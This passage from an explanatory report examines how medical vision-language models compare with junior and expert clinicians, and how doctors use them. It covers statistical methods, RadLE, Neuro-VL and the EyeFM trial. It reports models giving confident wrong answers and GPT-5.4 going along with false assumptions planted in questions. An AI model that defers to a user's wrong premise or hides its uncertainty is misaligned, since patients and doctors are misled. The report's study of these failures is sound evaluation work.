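Rankings also changed from site to site. MedVersa came first at several of the 30 largest sites and between 17th and 20th at others, and CXRMate ranged from 1st to 21st. Differences in patients, equipment and the local radiologists' writing style could all contribute, and a score based on a reference report cannot distinguish differences in style from real errors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models were not ready to report without supervision but could draft reports for a radiologist to check. The models date from early 2025 or before. The emergency department study, in which AIRead had fewer serious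 disagreements than the hospital's radiologists, suggests that the best systems have since improved on chest X-rays, although its case mix and scoring method were different.

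## Making the comparison with junior clinicians fair

### Who counts as junior

Studies differ in whom they count as junior. The six juniors whom Holland and colleagues compared with RetinaVLM had 2, 3, 5, 8, 10 and 15 years' experience. *VisionUnite*, by Li, Song and colleagues (2024), tested a VLM for photographs of the retina against one ophthalmologist with one year of clinical experience. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, by Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), included four radiology trainees in a group of readers that ranged from first-year residents to senior radiologists. A model could match an ophthalmologist with one year's experience and do much worse than one with 15, and both results would count as comparisons with junior ophthalmologists.

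Holland and colleagues report a single staging score, 0.77, for all six juniors combined. Two of the six staged each of the 276 images, which makes 552 answers, or 92 per doctor if they shared the work evenly. Many combinations of individual scores would average 0.77, and the table shows two invented examples.

| | Two least experienced doctors | Other four doctors | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal skill | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
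| Skill grows with experience | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

RetinaVLM-Specialist scored 0.63. If the juniors were equally skilled, the model would be well behind all of them. If skill grew with experience, the model would be almost level with the two newest doctors and 20 points behind the other four. In that case, a clinic might reasonably consider it as a second opinion for new trainees.

The study gives only limited evidence of how much the juniors differed. The doctor with ten years' experience wrote more comprehensive training reports than the doctor with three. For the referral test, the preprint by Holland and colleagues plots the two juniors separately in a figure but gives only their combined error rates in the text. Separate scores for all six would be more useful, although each would be imprecise. With 92 images, a score of 0.77 has a 95% interval of about nine percentage points on either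 side.

The most relevant comparison is with the person who would otherwise read the scan. That is an optometrist for a model that screens people at a high-street optician's, and may be a second-year trainee for a model that sorts referrals at a hospital. If the clinician average at the hospital includes a doctor with 15 years' experience, the standard is too high.

### Giving people and models the same task

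A fair comparison must give every reader the same images, patient history, written rules and answer format, and a realistic amount of time. In Holland and colleagues' referral test, the juniors saw full scans of both eyes while the model saw one slice, and the juniors and the model followed different rules for fluid caused by traction. These differences bias the comparison in opposite directions, so nobody can correct the scores for them afterwards.

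Datta and colleagues compared humans and AI under more equal conditions. All readers, human and AI, saw one image per case without any history and gave the single most specific diagnosis they could. Experts who did not know the source of each answer scored an exact match as 1 point, a partly correct diagnosis as half a point and a wrong one as zero.

Testing clinicians and models under identical conditions can still be artificial. Radiologists normally know why a patient needs a scan, can look at earlier scans and can ask a colleague. Removing all of that allows a clean comparison of image reading, but a hospital choosing between a trainee and a model also needs to know how each performs with the information it would normally have. A study can measure both by testing the clinicians and the model twice, once with the image alone and once with the usual records, and should report the two results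 separately.

Time is harder to equalise because models and people use it differently. Datta and colleagues ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. Its average response time rose from 10.5 to 28.8 to 65.6 seconds, but its accuracy barely changed (25%, 25% and 26%). People may gain more from extra time, especially on a hard case. The study's methods section lists no time limit for the doctors, so they may have scored higher than they would during a busy shift.

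The form of an answer can also reveal whether a doctor or a model wrote it. Li and colleagues required every answer to be a coherent paragraph without superfluous AI-generated text. Three ophthalmologists with more than ten years' experience then marked the answers. They counted any extra diagnosis as an error, which stops the doctor or a model from gaining marks by listing every possible disease. They also ranked the four answers to each question by how well they agreed with the correct diagnosis.

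### Comparing readers patient by patient

When a model and a doctor judge the same patients, McNemar's test compares b, the number of patients only the model judged correctly, with c, the number only the doctor judged correctly. The usual statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c).

This formula is an approximation that works poorly when there are few disagreements, and an exact version is then safer. If the two readers were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a coin. With n = b + c disagreements, of which m went to the reader who won fewer, the p-value is

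p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. It is the probability that two equally good readers would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

RetinaVLM-Specialist found 23 of the 29 urgent patients and the juniors found about 20. Their separate 95% intervals overlap heavily, but these don't account for both readers judging the same patients. If the model and a junior disagreed on seven urgent patients, with the model right on five and the junior on two, then p = 2 × (1 + 7 + 21) / 128 = 0.45, so equally good readers would produce a split at least this uneven almost half the time.

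Holland and colleagues do not publish the actual split, but the totals limit what it can be. The model must have found three more patients than the juniors, and it missed only six, so the juniors alone can have found no more than six. The table covers the two extremes and the example. The difference in sensitivity is 3/29, or about 10 points in the model's favour, and its approximate 95% interval is

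(b − c)/N ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

where N is 29, the number of urgent patients.

| Urgent patients found only by the model | Found only by the juniors | Exact p-value | Interval for the model's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | −1 to 21 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.45 | −7 to 28 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.61 | −16 to 36 |

The model's lead in sensitivity is not statistically significant under any possible split. Among the 66 patients who did not need urgent care, the model raised 17 false alarms and the juniors about 2. By the same method, this difference is significant (p < 0.001), whether or not the juniors' false alarms were for the same patients as the model's.

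For staging, the preprint reports a McNemar statistic of 34.3 in the juniors' favour, which is odd. The juniors' score corresponds to about 39 more correct images than the model's. If the test counted each image once, a statistic of 34.3 would mean that the model and the juniors disagreed on only about 44 images, and that the model was right on only about 3 of the 60 or so images the juniors got wrong. More likely, the test counted both juniors' answers for each image and so used the model's answer twice. This would exaggerate the certainty of the result, but a statistic half as large would still give a p-value below 0.0001.

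The preprint's results table tests each model against the one listed above it, so it compares RetinaVLM-Specialist with RetinaVLM-Base but not directly with GPT-4o. For referral, the p-value for this comparison is 0.05, although the F1 scores are 0.67 and 0.26. With 95 patients, even a large difference in F1 can be hard to separate from chance.

### "No significant difference" does not mean "equal"

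A p-value of 0.45 means that the data are compatible with equal skill, but they may also be compatible with a large difference. In the five-to-two example, the model could be anywhere from 7 points worse than the juniors to 28 points better. Small studies produce wide confidence intervals, so the fewer patients a team tests, the more likely it is to find "no significant difference" between a model and a doctor.

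To show that a model is about as good as a doctor, researchers need a non-inferiority test. Before collecting data, they choose a margin δ, the largest shortfall they would accept. The model passes if the whole interval for its score minus the doctor's lies above −δ. With a margin of 10 points, RetinaVLM-Specialist's sensitivity would pass in the first two rows of the table and fail in the third. Its specificity was about 23 points lower than the juniors' and would fail under any split, because even the most favourable interval reaches no higher than −11. A referral model must pass on both measures, because a model that called every patient urgent would have perfect sensitivity.

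The margin is a clinical judgment. A margin of 10 points would allow a model to miss 10 more of every 100 urgent patients than a junior doctor does, which is hard to defend when a missed case of wet AMD can cost a patient their sight. But a narrow margin requires many more patients. For an 80% chance of passing when the two readers are in fact equally good, the number of urgent patients needed is roughly

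N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × q / δ²

where q is the share of patients on whom the readers disagree. With seven disagreements among 29 patients, q is 0.24, so a 10-point margin needs about 190 urgent patients and a 5-point margin about 760. If 31% of referrals are urgent, as they were in the Southampton set, the study would need about 620 or 2,500 referrals in all. Holland and colleagues had 95.

The VisionUnite study has a better case for calling its model and its junior doctor "comparable", at least on these numbers. Li and colleagues asked three questions about each of 180 photographs, and VisionUnite's accuracy was about 4.5 points higher than the doctor's (p = 0.0876). That p-value implies a confidence interval of about −1 to 10 points, so the model would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of only 2 points. However, a reader who misreads a photograph will probably get more than one of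 its questions wrong, so the 540 answers contain less information than 540 independent answers would. If the three answers about each photograph were always all right or all wrong, the interval would be about −4 to 13 points.

The model did best on the first question about each photograph. On that question, its error rate for healthy eyes was 3.85% (2 of 52 photographs), against 15.38% (8 of 52) for the doctor. The doctor did better on photographs with several signs of disease, answering 75% of those questions correctly. On AMD and diabetic retinopathy, the doctor lost marks mainly by naming the wrong stage, and might have scored higher than the model on a test that asked only whether the disease was present.

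VisionUnite also had an advantage because Li and colleagues took the test photographs from the collection they had built to train it, which combines 53 existing datasets. The comparison with a single doctor is a more serious problem, because adding more photographs would not show whether that doctor was typical of ophthalmologists with one year's experience.

### The doctors are a sample too

Patients vary in how hard they are to diagnose, and doctors vary in skill. A study that tests only a few doctors therefore has two sources of chance error. Multi-reader multi-case analysis, or MRMC, accounts for both by treating the doctors as a random sample of all similar doctors, just as ordinary statistics treats the patients as a sample of all similar patients. If J doctors each read the same K cases, the variance of their average score is approximately

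σ²_R / J + σ²_C / K + σ²_E / (J × K)

σ²_R measures how much doctors differ in skill, and σ²_C measures how much cases differ in difficulty. σ²_E covers everything else, such as one doctor having seen many cases of a particular disease. Adding cases shrinks the second and third terms but not the first.

The juniors in the referral test were two doctors. If accuracy varied between junior ophthalmologists with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of two doctors would have a standard error of at least 7 points and a 95% interval of about 14 points on either side, however many patients' scans they read. With ten doctors, the interval would shrink to about 6 points on either side.

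Holland and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling images but not doctors, so the juniors' staging interval of 0.72 to 0.82 applies only to the six who took part. If skill varied by the same 10 points, an interval for junior ophthalmologists in general would be closer to 0.68 to 0.86. The model's 14-point deficit against juniors in general would then be much less certain, though its deficit against these six would be unchanged.

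Datta and colleagues averaged their four trainees' scores on each case and compared that average with each model's score. This correctly pairs the scores by case, but treats the four trainees as the only ones of interest. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that groups of four limit what the study can show about variation between readers.

### Pooled results for non-experts and experts

Combining many studies should reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing small groups of doctors. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) pooled 83 studies of diagnosis by generative AI that appeared between June 2018 and June 2024. The models' overall accuracy was 52.1%. The table shows how much higher the physicians' accuracy was.

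| Compared with | Physicians' lead, in points | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physicians | 9.9 | −2.3 to 22.0 | 0.10 |
| Non-expert physicians | 0.6 | −14.5 to 15.7 | 0.93 |
| Expert physicians | 15.8 | 4.4 to 27.1 | 0.007 |

The models and non-experts scored about the same, but the interval for the difference runs from 15 points in the non-experts' favor to 15 points in the models' favor. The models would therefore fail a non-inferiority test with any reasonable margin. The evidence that the models do worse than experts is much stronger, because the whole interval for that difference is in the experts' favor.

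Only 17 of the 83 studies included physicians, and 9 of those had a non-expert group, with between 11 and 500 cases each. Three of the nine tested GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that reads images, and the other six tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the comparison with non-experts mostly concerns language models from 2022 and 2023 rather than VLMs. Takita and colleagues rated 76% of all the studies at high risk of bias, mainly because of small test sets and unknown training data, and found signs that the published studies were not representative of the research.

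Their results for individual models show how a lack of data can make a model appear to match experts. GPT-4, which 54 of the studies tested, was significantly worse than the experts. Perplexity and GPT-4o, which appeared in two studies each, showed no significant difference from experts. GPT-4o was probably better than GPT-4, but nothing similar explains Perplexity's result. With so few studies, the analysis could easily have missed a large deficit.

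Specialists far outperformed five VLMs on the same 100 brain and spine cases. The readers received selected images and a clinical note averaging just over nine words. Experienced neuroradiologists ranked the correct diagnosis first in 86.2% of cases. The best model, Gemini 2.0, did so in 35% and listed it among its top three in 52%. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025. The study included no trainees, so it cannot show how the models compare with junior radiologists.

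That study also classified errors by the harm they could cause, such as delaying treatment of an urgent condition or confusing benign and malignant tumours. The models gave potentially harmful answers in 28% to 45% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 15% for the neuroradiologists. One of the more accurate models did so in more than a third of cases, so accuracy alone would have been a poor guide to which model was safest. The same could be true when comparing a model with a trainee. The neuroradiologists' harm rate is slightly higher than their error rate of 13.8%, perhaps because some errors counted in more than one category.

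### Radiology's Last Exam, version 1

Datta and colleagues built a test of difficult cases to compare general-purpose models with novice and expert radiologists. Radiologists and residents from several institutions submitted cases, and two board-certified radiologists chose 50: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. Both had seen each type of case within the previous five years, in practice or in board examinations. Every case had to have one clear diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. The team searched for copies of the images online, found none and kept the set private.

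Four board-certified radiologists and four trainees read all 50 cases. Five models each read the same cases three times through their ordinary web interfaces in August 2025.

| Reader | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologists | 83% | 75–90% |
| Radiology trainees | 45% | 39–52% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 20–42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 19–39% |
| o3 | 23% | 14–33% |
| Grok-4 | 12% | 6–19% |
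| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% | 0–3% |

The team also sorted the models' errors by reading the reasoning they wrote before answering. Some errors were perceptual. GPT-5 missed a ureterocele, a swelling at the lower end of the tube from the kidney to the bladder, and reported cysts in normal kidneys. In other cases, the model identified the right signs but drew the wrong conclusion. It reported a raised collarbone but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder instead of an injury to the joint at the end of the collarbone. A few answers contradicted the model's own description, as when GPT-5 described over-inflated lungs and then called the X-ray normal. These categories help explain what went wrong, but the team identified them from a limited number of examples and did not publish how often each occurred.

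The preprint's accuracy figures for the trainees are inconsistent. It gives their overall score as 45%, but they scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which average 56% when weighted by the number of cases. Their scores by body system are all between 52% and 59%, so no weighting of either set could produce 45%. The radiologists' scores by type of scan average about 87% rather than the reported 83%. All five models' scores match their overall figures, so the error seems to lie in how the team combined the human scores. The published data are not enough to tell which set of human scores is right.

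The preprint also reports an impossible value, 336, for the Friedman statistic, which tests whether several groups of readers differ on the same cases. With 50 cases and seven groups, the statistic cannot exceed 50 × 6 = 300. The reported effect size implies a value of 168, exactly half the printed figure. Neither mistake undermines the finding that radiologists did far better than the models of August 2025, but the trainees' true score matters for what came next.

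In November 2025, the team ran the same 50 cases on Google's new model, Gemini 3.0 Pro. It scored 51% through a web interface (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*). Three further runs through Google's programming interface, with the model set to reason at length, scored 59%, 52% and 60%, averaging 57%. In a case of acute appendicitis that GPT-5 had failed, GPT-5 had wavered between two other bowel conditions, whereas Gemini 3.0 Pro located the appendix, described its swelling and ruled out similar diseases one by one.

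Within about three months, Gemini 3.0 Pro had nearly doubled the best model score on the test. It is less clear whether it beat the trainees, because its lead of 51% to 45% is three points out of 50, well within the range of chance. If the trainees actually scored about 56%, as their results by type of scan imply, the web version scored below them and the longer-reasoning version scored about the same. The update repeats the 45% figure and does not test the difference statistically.

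### Version 2 and the value of saying "I don't know"

The second version of the test, from 2026, has 200 cases and scores confidence as well as accuracy. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, readers rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 4. A correct answer earns more points the more confident the reader is, and a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one would have earned at that confidence. Readers can also answer "I don't know", which scores zero. The maximum is 2,000 points, or 10 per case.

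This rule can reverse a ranking based on accuracy. Suppose one reader answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 120 right and 80 wrong, for a score of (120 − 80) × 10 = 400. A second reader gets only 100 right, makes 20 confident errors and answers "I don't know" to the other 80, but scores (100 − 20) × 10 = 800. In a hospital, the second reader would pass 80 cases to a colleague and send out 20 wrong diagnoses, compared with 80 from the first.

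A panel of radiologists scored 988.7 points, and the best of the 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at recognizing which cases to leave to a human. Open models and those with specialist medical training tried to answer almost every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. This is a serious weakness in the kind of model that hospitals can run on their own computers. Several models would have scored much higher if they had declined more cases.

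According to The Decoder, the most accurate models were nearly level with the radiologists on accuracy alone. Gemini 3 Pro was 26 to 32 points behind them on version 1, and it is the same model, so the gap cannot have narrowed because the model improved. The new cases may have been harder for people, the panel may have been different, or the radiologists may have used "I don't know" more often, which lowers their accuracy but protects their score. The comparison group is a panel of radiologists, so the result also does not measure how trainees would do. Developers have since released newer models, and the lab that runs the test, at Ashoka University in India, plans to add new models as they appear.

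### Hard cases and routine work

Datta and colleagues state that they deliberately chose difficult cases and that the results do not carry over to routine practice. They wanted cases that separate novices from experts, which makes the gap between trainees and radiologists larger than it would be on ordinary cases. This selection also leaves out the most common decision in routine reading, whether anything is wrong. Every case in the first version has a diagnosis to name, so the test cannot measure how often a model would report disease in a healthy patient.

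Hard cases contribute little to overall accuracy on a routine workload. Suppose that 2% of a hospital's scans are as difficult as those in Radiology's Last Exam, and that a trainee and a model are each right on 95% of the rest. If the trainee gets 45% of the hard cases right and the model gets 30%, as GPT-5 did, their overall accuracy would be 94.0% and 93.7%.

| Reader | Ordinary cases (98%) | Hard cases (2%) | All cases |
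|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee | 95% | 45% | 94.0% |
| Model that is weaker on hard cases | 95% | 30% | 93.7% |
| Model that is weaker on ordinary cases | 90% | 45% | 89.1% |

The first model scores 15 points below the trainee on the hard cases but performs almost as well over a month's work. The second matches the trainee on the hard cases but makes almost twice as many errors as the trainee overall. Radiology's Last Exam would rank the two models in the wrong order for this hospital.

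The first version of the test also prevents trainees from asking for help. In practice, a trainee who cannot interpret a scan shows it to a senior colleague, so a score of 45% on cases read alone overstates the number of wrong reports that would reach patients. A model used without supervision has no such safeguard unless it can recognize cases it cannot interpret, which the second version is meant to measure.

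A model can score well on routine cases while failing on the rare conditions that do the most harm, and a few hundred consecutive patients may include none of those. A study meant to inform a hospital's decision could therefore test the same trainees and models on two sets, one of consecutive patients and one of rare or dangerous cases. It should report the results separately, because an average would depend on how many rare or dangerous cases the researchers chose to include.

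## What happens when clinicians use the models

The tests described so far score the model and the clinician separately. In a clinic, a doctor would usually see the model's answer before making the decision, so the result depends on how the doctor responds as well as on how often the model is right.

### Accepting, rejecting and checking advice

Suppose that a doctor and a model read the same 100 scans. Both are right on 70, only the doctor is right on 10, only the model is right on 15, and both are wrong on 5. Alone, the doctor scores 80 and the model 85. If the doctor then looks at the model's answers and may switch, the final score is

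80 + 15a − 10b

where a is the share of the model's 15 useful corrections that the doctor accepts, and b is the share of the 10 misleading answers that the doctor accepts in place of a right one.

| How the doctor uses the model | a | b | Scans judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Always follows it | 1 | 1 | 85 |
| Accepts most corrections and few errors | 0.8 | 0.2 | 90 |
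| Accepts 40% of its suggestions, good or bad | 0.4 | 0.4 | 82 |
| Accepts few corrections and most errors | 0.2 | 0.6 | 77 |

The same model can raise a doctor's score by ten points or lower it by three. Automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's answer without checking it, makes doctors accept more of the model's wrong answers, while distrust makes them accept fewer of its correct ones.

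Doctors can reject many of an AI's correct findings. AuntMinnie's *AI improves chest x-ray interpretation in real-world study* describes an algorithm that marks abnormalities but writes no text. The algorithm alone found 82.5% of lung nodules, while radiologists found 56.7% without it and 62.9% with it. If these figures cover the same nodules, then out of every 100, the algorithm marked at least 26 that the radiologists missed on their own, yet with its help they found only about six more. Results were similar for pneumonia. The algorithm found 88.7% of cases, and radiologists found 67.3% without it and 71.9% with it. The radiologists' specificity did not fall, so their caution about the algorithm's marks may have spared some patients a false alarm.

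Checking the advice also takes time. Curtis Langlotz, a past president of the Radiological Society of North America, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to decide whether each mark is real. In the earlier screening example, RetinaVLM-Specialist would raise about 2,500 false alarms among 10,000 people. Dismissing them at one minute each would take a doctor about 42 hours.

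Other tools do save time. Hall (2026) reports in *Chest CT AI Software Facilitates Nearly 15 Percent Reduction in Reporting Time* that software for assessing lung nodules cut the median reporting time for a chest CT by just over three minutes. The study was retrospective, so differences between the scans or the readers may explain part of the saving.

### When the doctor misleads the model

Doctors can also influence the model, because a question can contain an assumption. Zhao, Rao and colleagues tested this in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026) with Neuro-VL, a VLM for brain scans. They trained it on about 911,000 MRI and CT studies from the American hospital system Michigan Medicine and compared it with the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4. Neuro-VL did better in 16 of 17 groups of questions about the location, appearance and diagnosis of abnormalities, with an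 average lead of 15.9 points.

To test misleading questions, the team used 320 studies that radiologists had reported as normal. It asked for a reading in neutral words, in words that assumed a disease, and in words that also named the disease's location. A model succeeded only if its answer asserted no significant disease. The team also used 246 MRI studies showing either a glioma (a kind of brain tumour) or an infarct (tissue that has died for lack of blood), and suggested a right or wrong diagnosis or location to the models. The table shows the percentage of successful answers.

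| Scan and question | Neuro-VL | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, neutral question | 96.1 | 87.7 |
| Normal, question assumes a disease | 95.6 | 64.1 |
| Normal, question assumes a disease and its location | 97.3 | 51.4 |
| Diseased, right diagnosis suggested | 95.1 | 99.6 |
| Diseased, wrong diagnosis suggested | 90.2 | 44.5 |
| Diseased, right location suggested | 100 | 100 |
| Diseased, wrong location suggested | 91.5 | 57.7 |

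GPT-5.4 gave the right diagnosis almost every time when the doctor's suggestion was right, but less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, which is when a doctor most needs a second opinion. On these figures, GPT-5.4 would be right more often than Neuro-VL only if doctors' suggestions were right more than 91% of the time, and much of its accuracy would then come from repeating those suggestions.

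A patient's history can mislead a model in the same way, even when the question is neutral. Across three kinds of suggestive history, GPT-5.4 reported no disease on 73.4% to 89.1% of the normal studies, and Neuro-VL on 94.4% to 99.7%. In one failure, after being told of a fever, GPT-5.4 described an apparent collection of pus on a normal MRI.

Neuro-VL's resistance comes partly from its training. Early versions tended to agree with whatever the question assumed, so the team paired questions written for one patient's scan with another patient's report and trained the model to correct the false assumptions. Because the test closely resembles this training, it is good evidence that developers can teach the skill but weaker evidence that Neuro-VL would resist kinds of pressure it was not trained on. A model's correction helps only if the doctor accepts it, and Zhao and colleagues are now studying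 clinicians working with Neuro-VL.

### Four ways to test a model in use

Researchers can study a model in use at several stages, each closer to ordinary care than the last.

| Design | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted reader study | Clinicians read stored cases with and without the model | Whether the advice changes their answers, and in which direction | How they would behave with a full clinic and real patients |
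| Silent running | The model reads live cases, but the clinic does not see its answers | Accuracy on the clinic's own patients, including those with poor scans | How clinicians would respond to the answers |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients or doctors get the model | The model's effect on decisions and on patients | Rare harms and later changes in the model or the patients |
| Monitoring after deployment | The clinic keeps comparing the model's answers with final reports | Rare errors and a decline in performance | What would have happened without the model |

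In a common form of reader study, each clinician reads every case twice, once with the model and once without, some weeks apart so that their memory of the first reading fades. Half start with the model and half without it, so that practice does not favour either condition. Because each clinician is compared with themselves, differences in skill between clinicians matter less than they do when two separate groups read the cases.

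A silent run comes before clinical use because it puts no patient at risk. The study of the diabetic retinopathy classifier DAIRET came close to one, because an ophthalmologist graded every patient's photographs regardless of the classifier's result. A VLM needs a silent run even more than a classifier does, because the run would show whether the model writes fluent reports on scans that failed to upload.

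If doctors choose when to use a model, they may use it for the easy patients or the hard ones, so comparing results would mix the model's effect with the differences between patients. Randomisation avoids this problem, which the other designs share. The two groups then differ only by chance, and researchers can calculate how large a difference chance could produce.

### The EyeFM trial

Randomised trials of VLMs are rare. Wu, Qian and colleagues reported one in *An eyecare foundation model for clinical assistance* (2025). They tested EyeFM, a VLM they had trained on 14.5 million eye images of five kinds and on clinical text. They intended it as a "copilot" that suggests a diagnosis before the doctor settles on one.

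Before the trial, 44 ophthalmologists in several countries tried EyeFM in a reader study. With EyeFM, they had higher sensitivity for common eye diseases and wrote better reports in less time, according to *The rise of multimodal foundation models in medicine and ophthalmology* (Ashraf, Adams and colleagues, 2026), a commentary on the work.

The trial took place at one screening centre in China, among people at high risk of retinal disease. It randomly assigned 668 participants to 16 ophthalmologists, half of whom worked with EyeFM and half without it. Experts set the reference standard.

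| Outcome | With EyeFM | Without EyeFM |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 92.2% | 75.4% |
| Correct referral | 92.2% | 80.5% |
| Median score for report standardisation | 37 | 33 |
| Patients who followed advice on managing their own condition | 70.1% | 49.1% |
| Patients who followed referral advice | 33.7% | 20.2% |

All of these differences were statistically significant. According to HEP Journals' *Ophthalmic Foundation Models* (2026), the doctors with EyeFM also spent an average of 63.3 seconds less writing a report. Patients in the two groups were about equally satisfied with the screening. The EyeFM group had the higher report score, 37 versus 33. The trial's abstract prints the scores as "33 versus 37", although it gives the EyeFM group first for every other outcome. Ashraf and colleagues describe a rise from 33 to 37, and a review by Qin, Zhao and colleagues, *Multimodal natural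 language processing in ophthalmology* (2026), also gives the EyeFM group the higher score.

The gain in diagnosis is large. A lead of 16.8 points means one more correct diagnosis for about every six patients, and the lead in referral means one more correct referral for about every nine. If the 668 results were independent, the 95% interval for the diagnostic lead would run from about 11 to 22 points. But only eight doctors worked in each group, and each saw about 42 patients. Patients who share a doctor also share that doctor's skill, which reduces the information they carry by a factor of

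1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of patients per doctor and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between doctors. If ρ is 5%, the factor is about 3, and the interval widens to between 7 and 26 points. If ρ were 20%, its lower end would be close to zero. EyeFM probably did help these doctors, but the size of the benefit is less certain than the number of patients suggests.

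The trial compared assisted doctors with unassisted ones and had no group in which EyeFM worked alone, so it cannot show whether the model is better than a doctor or whether the doctors improved on the model's own answers. If EyeFM alone would have diagnosed 95% of the participants correctly, the doctors made its results worse. Ashraf and colleagues report some evidence against that possibility. In an analysis after the trial, the ophthalmologists were more accurate at confirming that an eye was normal and EyeFM was better at finding abnormalities, so each could correct the other.

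The review *Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology* describes an earlier randomised trial, with 350 participants, that compared CC-Cruiser, a system for diagnosing cataract, with senior consultants. CC-Cruiser was right on 87.4% of diagnoses and 70.8% of treatment decisions, significantly less often than the consultants, but it took 2.79 minutes compared with their 8.53. This design suits a clinic that wants to replace a doctor's reading with a model's, while the EyeFM design suits one that plans to keep the doctor.

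Ashraf and colleagues list further limits. The trial ran at one centre with mainly middle-aged participants (mean age 57.5, 79.5% men), and EyeFM targets common retinal diseases. The trial measured diagnosis, reports and short-term behaviour, so nobody knows whether the patients kept more of their sight. Late AMD becomes much more common in old age, so a clinic like Southampton's would see a very different mix of disease.

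Better referral advice helps only if patients follow it. By follow-up, two thirds of the EyeFM group had not followed theirs. Qin, Zhao and colleagues cite a study in which young people with diabetes had an eye examination by an autonomous AI system at their ordinary clinic appointment. All of them completed the examination and 64% went on to see an eye care provider, compared with 22% on each measure in usual care.

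The same review describes an earlier system from the EyeFM team, DeepDR-LLM, which raised primary care physicians' accuracy at identifying diabetic retinopathy that needs referral from 81.0% to 92.3%. This is a closer comparison for the opticians in Holland and colleagues' study than a trial with ophthalmologists, though the diseases and images differ.

Accounts of the trial differ. *Clinical trial shows "eye care copilot" can improve retinal disease diagnoses*, an Ohio State University article by Trinoskey, merges the reader study with the trial and describes 44 randomised ophthalmologists reading the images of the 668 participants. The article also quotes a caution from Sayoko Moroi, who co-authored the trial, that image screening cannot replace a pressure measurement for glaucoma or an eye test for glasses.

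### One assisted study among eighteen

Much of the evidence on doctors working with VLMs comes from the EyeFM trial. In *Do Multimodal Vision-Language Models Enhance the Medical Diagnostic Process?*, Eauchai, Otálora González and colleagues (2026) searched the literature to December 2025 and screened 7,821 articles for studies in which a VLM diagnosed real adult patients from images and clinical text. Of the 18 studies that qualified, only the EyeFM trial tested doctors assisted by a VLM, so the review's statement that assisted doctors are more accurate is based on that one trial. The review's table lists the trial as multicentre, although only the earlier reader study covered several countries.

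Three other studies compared doctors with a VLM working alone, and their results conflict. One tested GPT-4V on 40 patients with eye conditions, and another tested GPT-4o against radiology residents on 45 emergency abdominal CT cases. In both, the doctors were slightly more accurate, and the review calls the performance comparable. In the third, with 53 patients who had one of two kinds of tumour near the ear, three general-purpose models were right in 18.9% to 52.8% of cases, a radiologist in 79.2% and a neuroradiologist in 92.5%.

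The first two results are weak evidence of equality. With 45 patients, a reader who is right on 70% of cases has a 95% confidence interval of about ±13 points, so a study of that size could miss a large difference. All three studies tested models from 2025 or earlier. The reviewers rated 13 of the 18 studies at high risk of bias, mainly because of small or poorly documented datasets. None of the 18 measured time to diagnosis, so they cannot show whether a VLM helps doctors diagnose sooner.

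### Radiologists working from AI drafts

Doctors seem most likely to save time when the models draft reports, because they edit a text instead of writing one. First Read, a still-investigational product from the radiology software company Aidoc, drafts reports from medical images and is meant to reduce the time radiologists spend on interpretation and reporting.

Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes results the company released at the end of November 2026 on more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases. Independent subspecialist radiologists rated finished reports on a scale adapted from RADPEER, without knowing which ones a colleague had written with First Read. The table shows the percentage of reports in each category.

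| | With First Read | Without |
|---|---|---|
| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 97.0 | 94.5 |
| CT: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed with the report | 96.2 | 93.9 |
| Chest X-ray: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 3.3 | 4.8 |

Radiologists using First Read had 20 fewer important discrepancies per 1,000 CT reports and 15 fewer per 1,000 X-ray reports. The company presents these as relative reductions of 45% and 31%, which are correct but sound larger. It calls the study preliminary and has an obvious interest in the result.

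The conclusion depends on whether the two groups of scans were alike. If radiologists used First Read more often on simpler scans, reports written with it would have fewer discrepancies even if the drafts didn't help. Random assignment would rule this out. The absolute rates also depend heavily on the reviewers. In the emergency department study of chest X-rays described earlier, raters found disagreements likely to matter in 30.3% of the radiologists' own reports, about six times the 4.8% here.

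According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the company acknowledges that generative AI can make errors and cause automation bias, and relies on a radiologist to approve every report, a safeguard that automation bias weakens. The five radiologists in the study described earlier approved more and more drafts without edits. They may have grown familiar with good drafts, or they may have checked less carefully. Researchers could test these explanations in a reader study by planting errors in the drafts of stored cases and counting how many the radiologists correct.

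### Watching for errors after deployment

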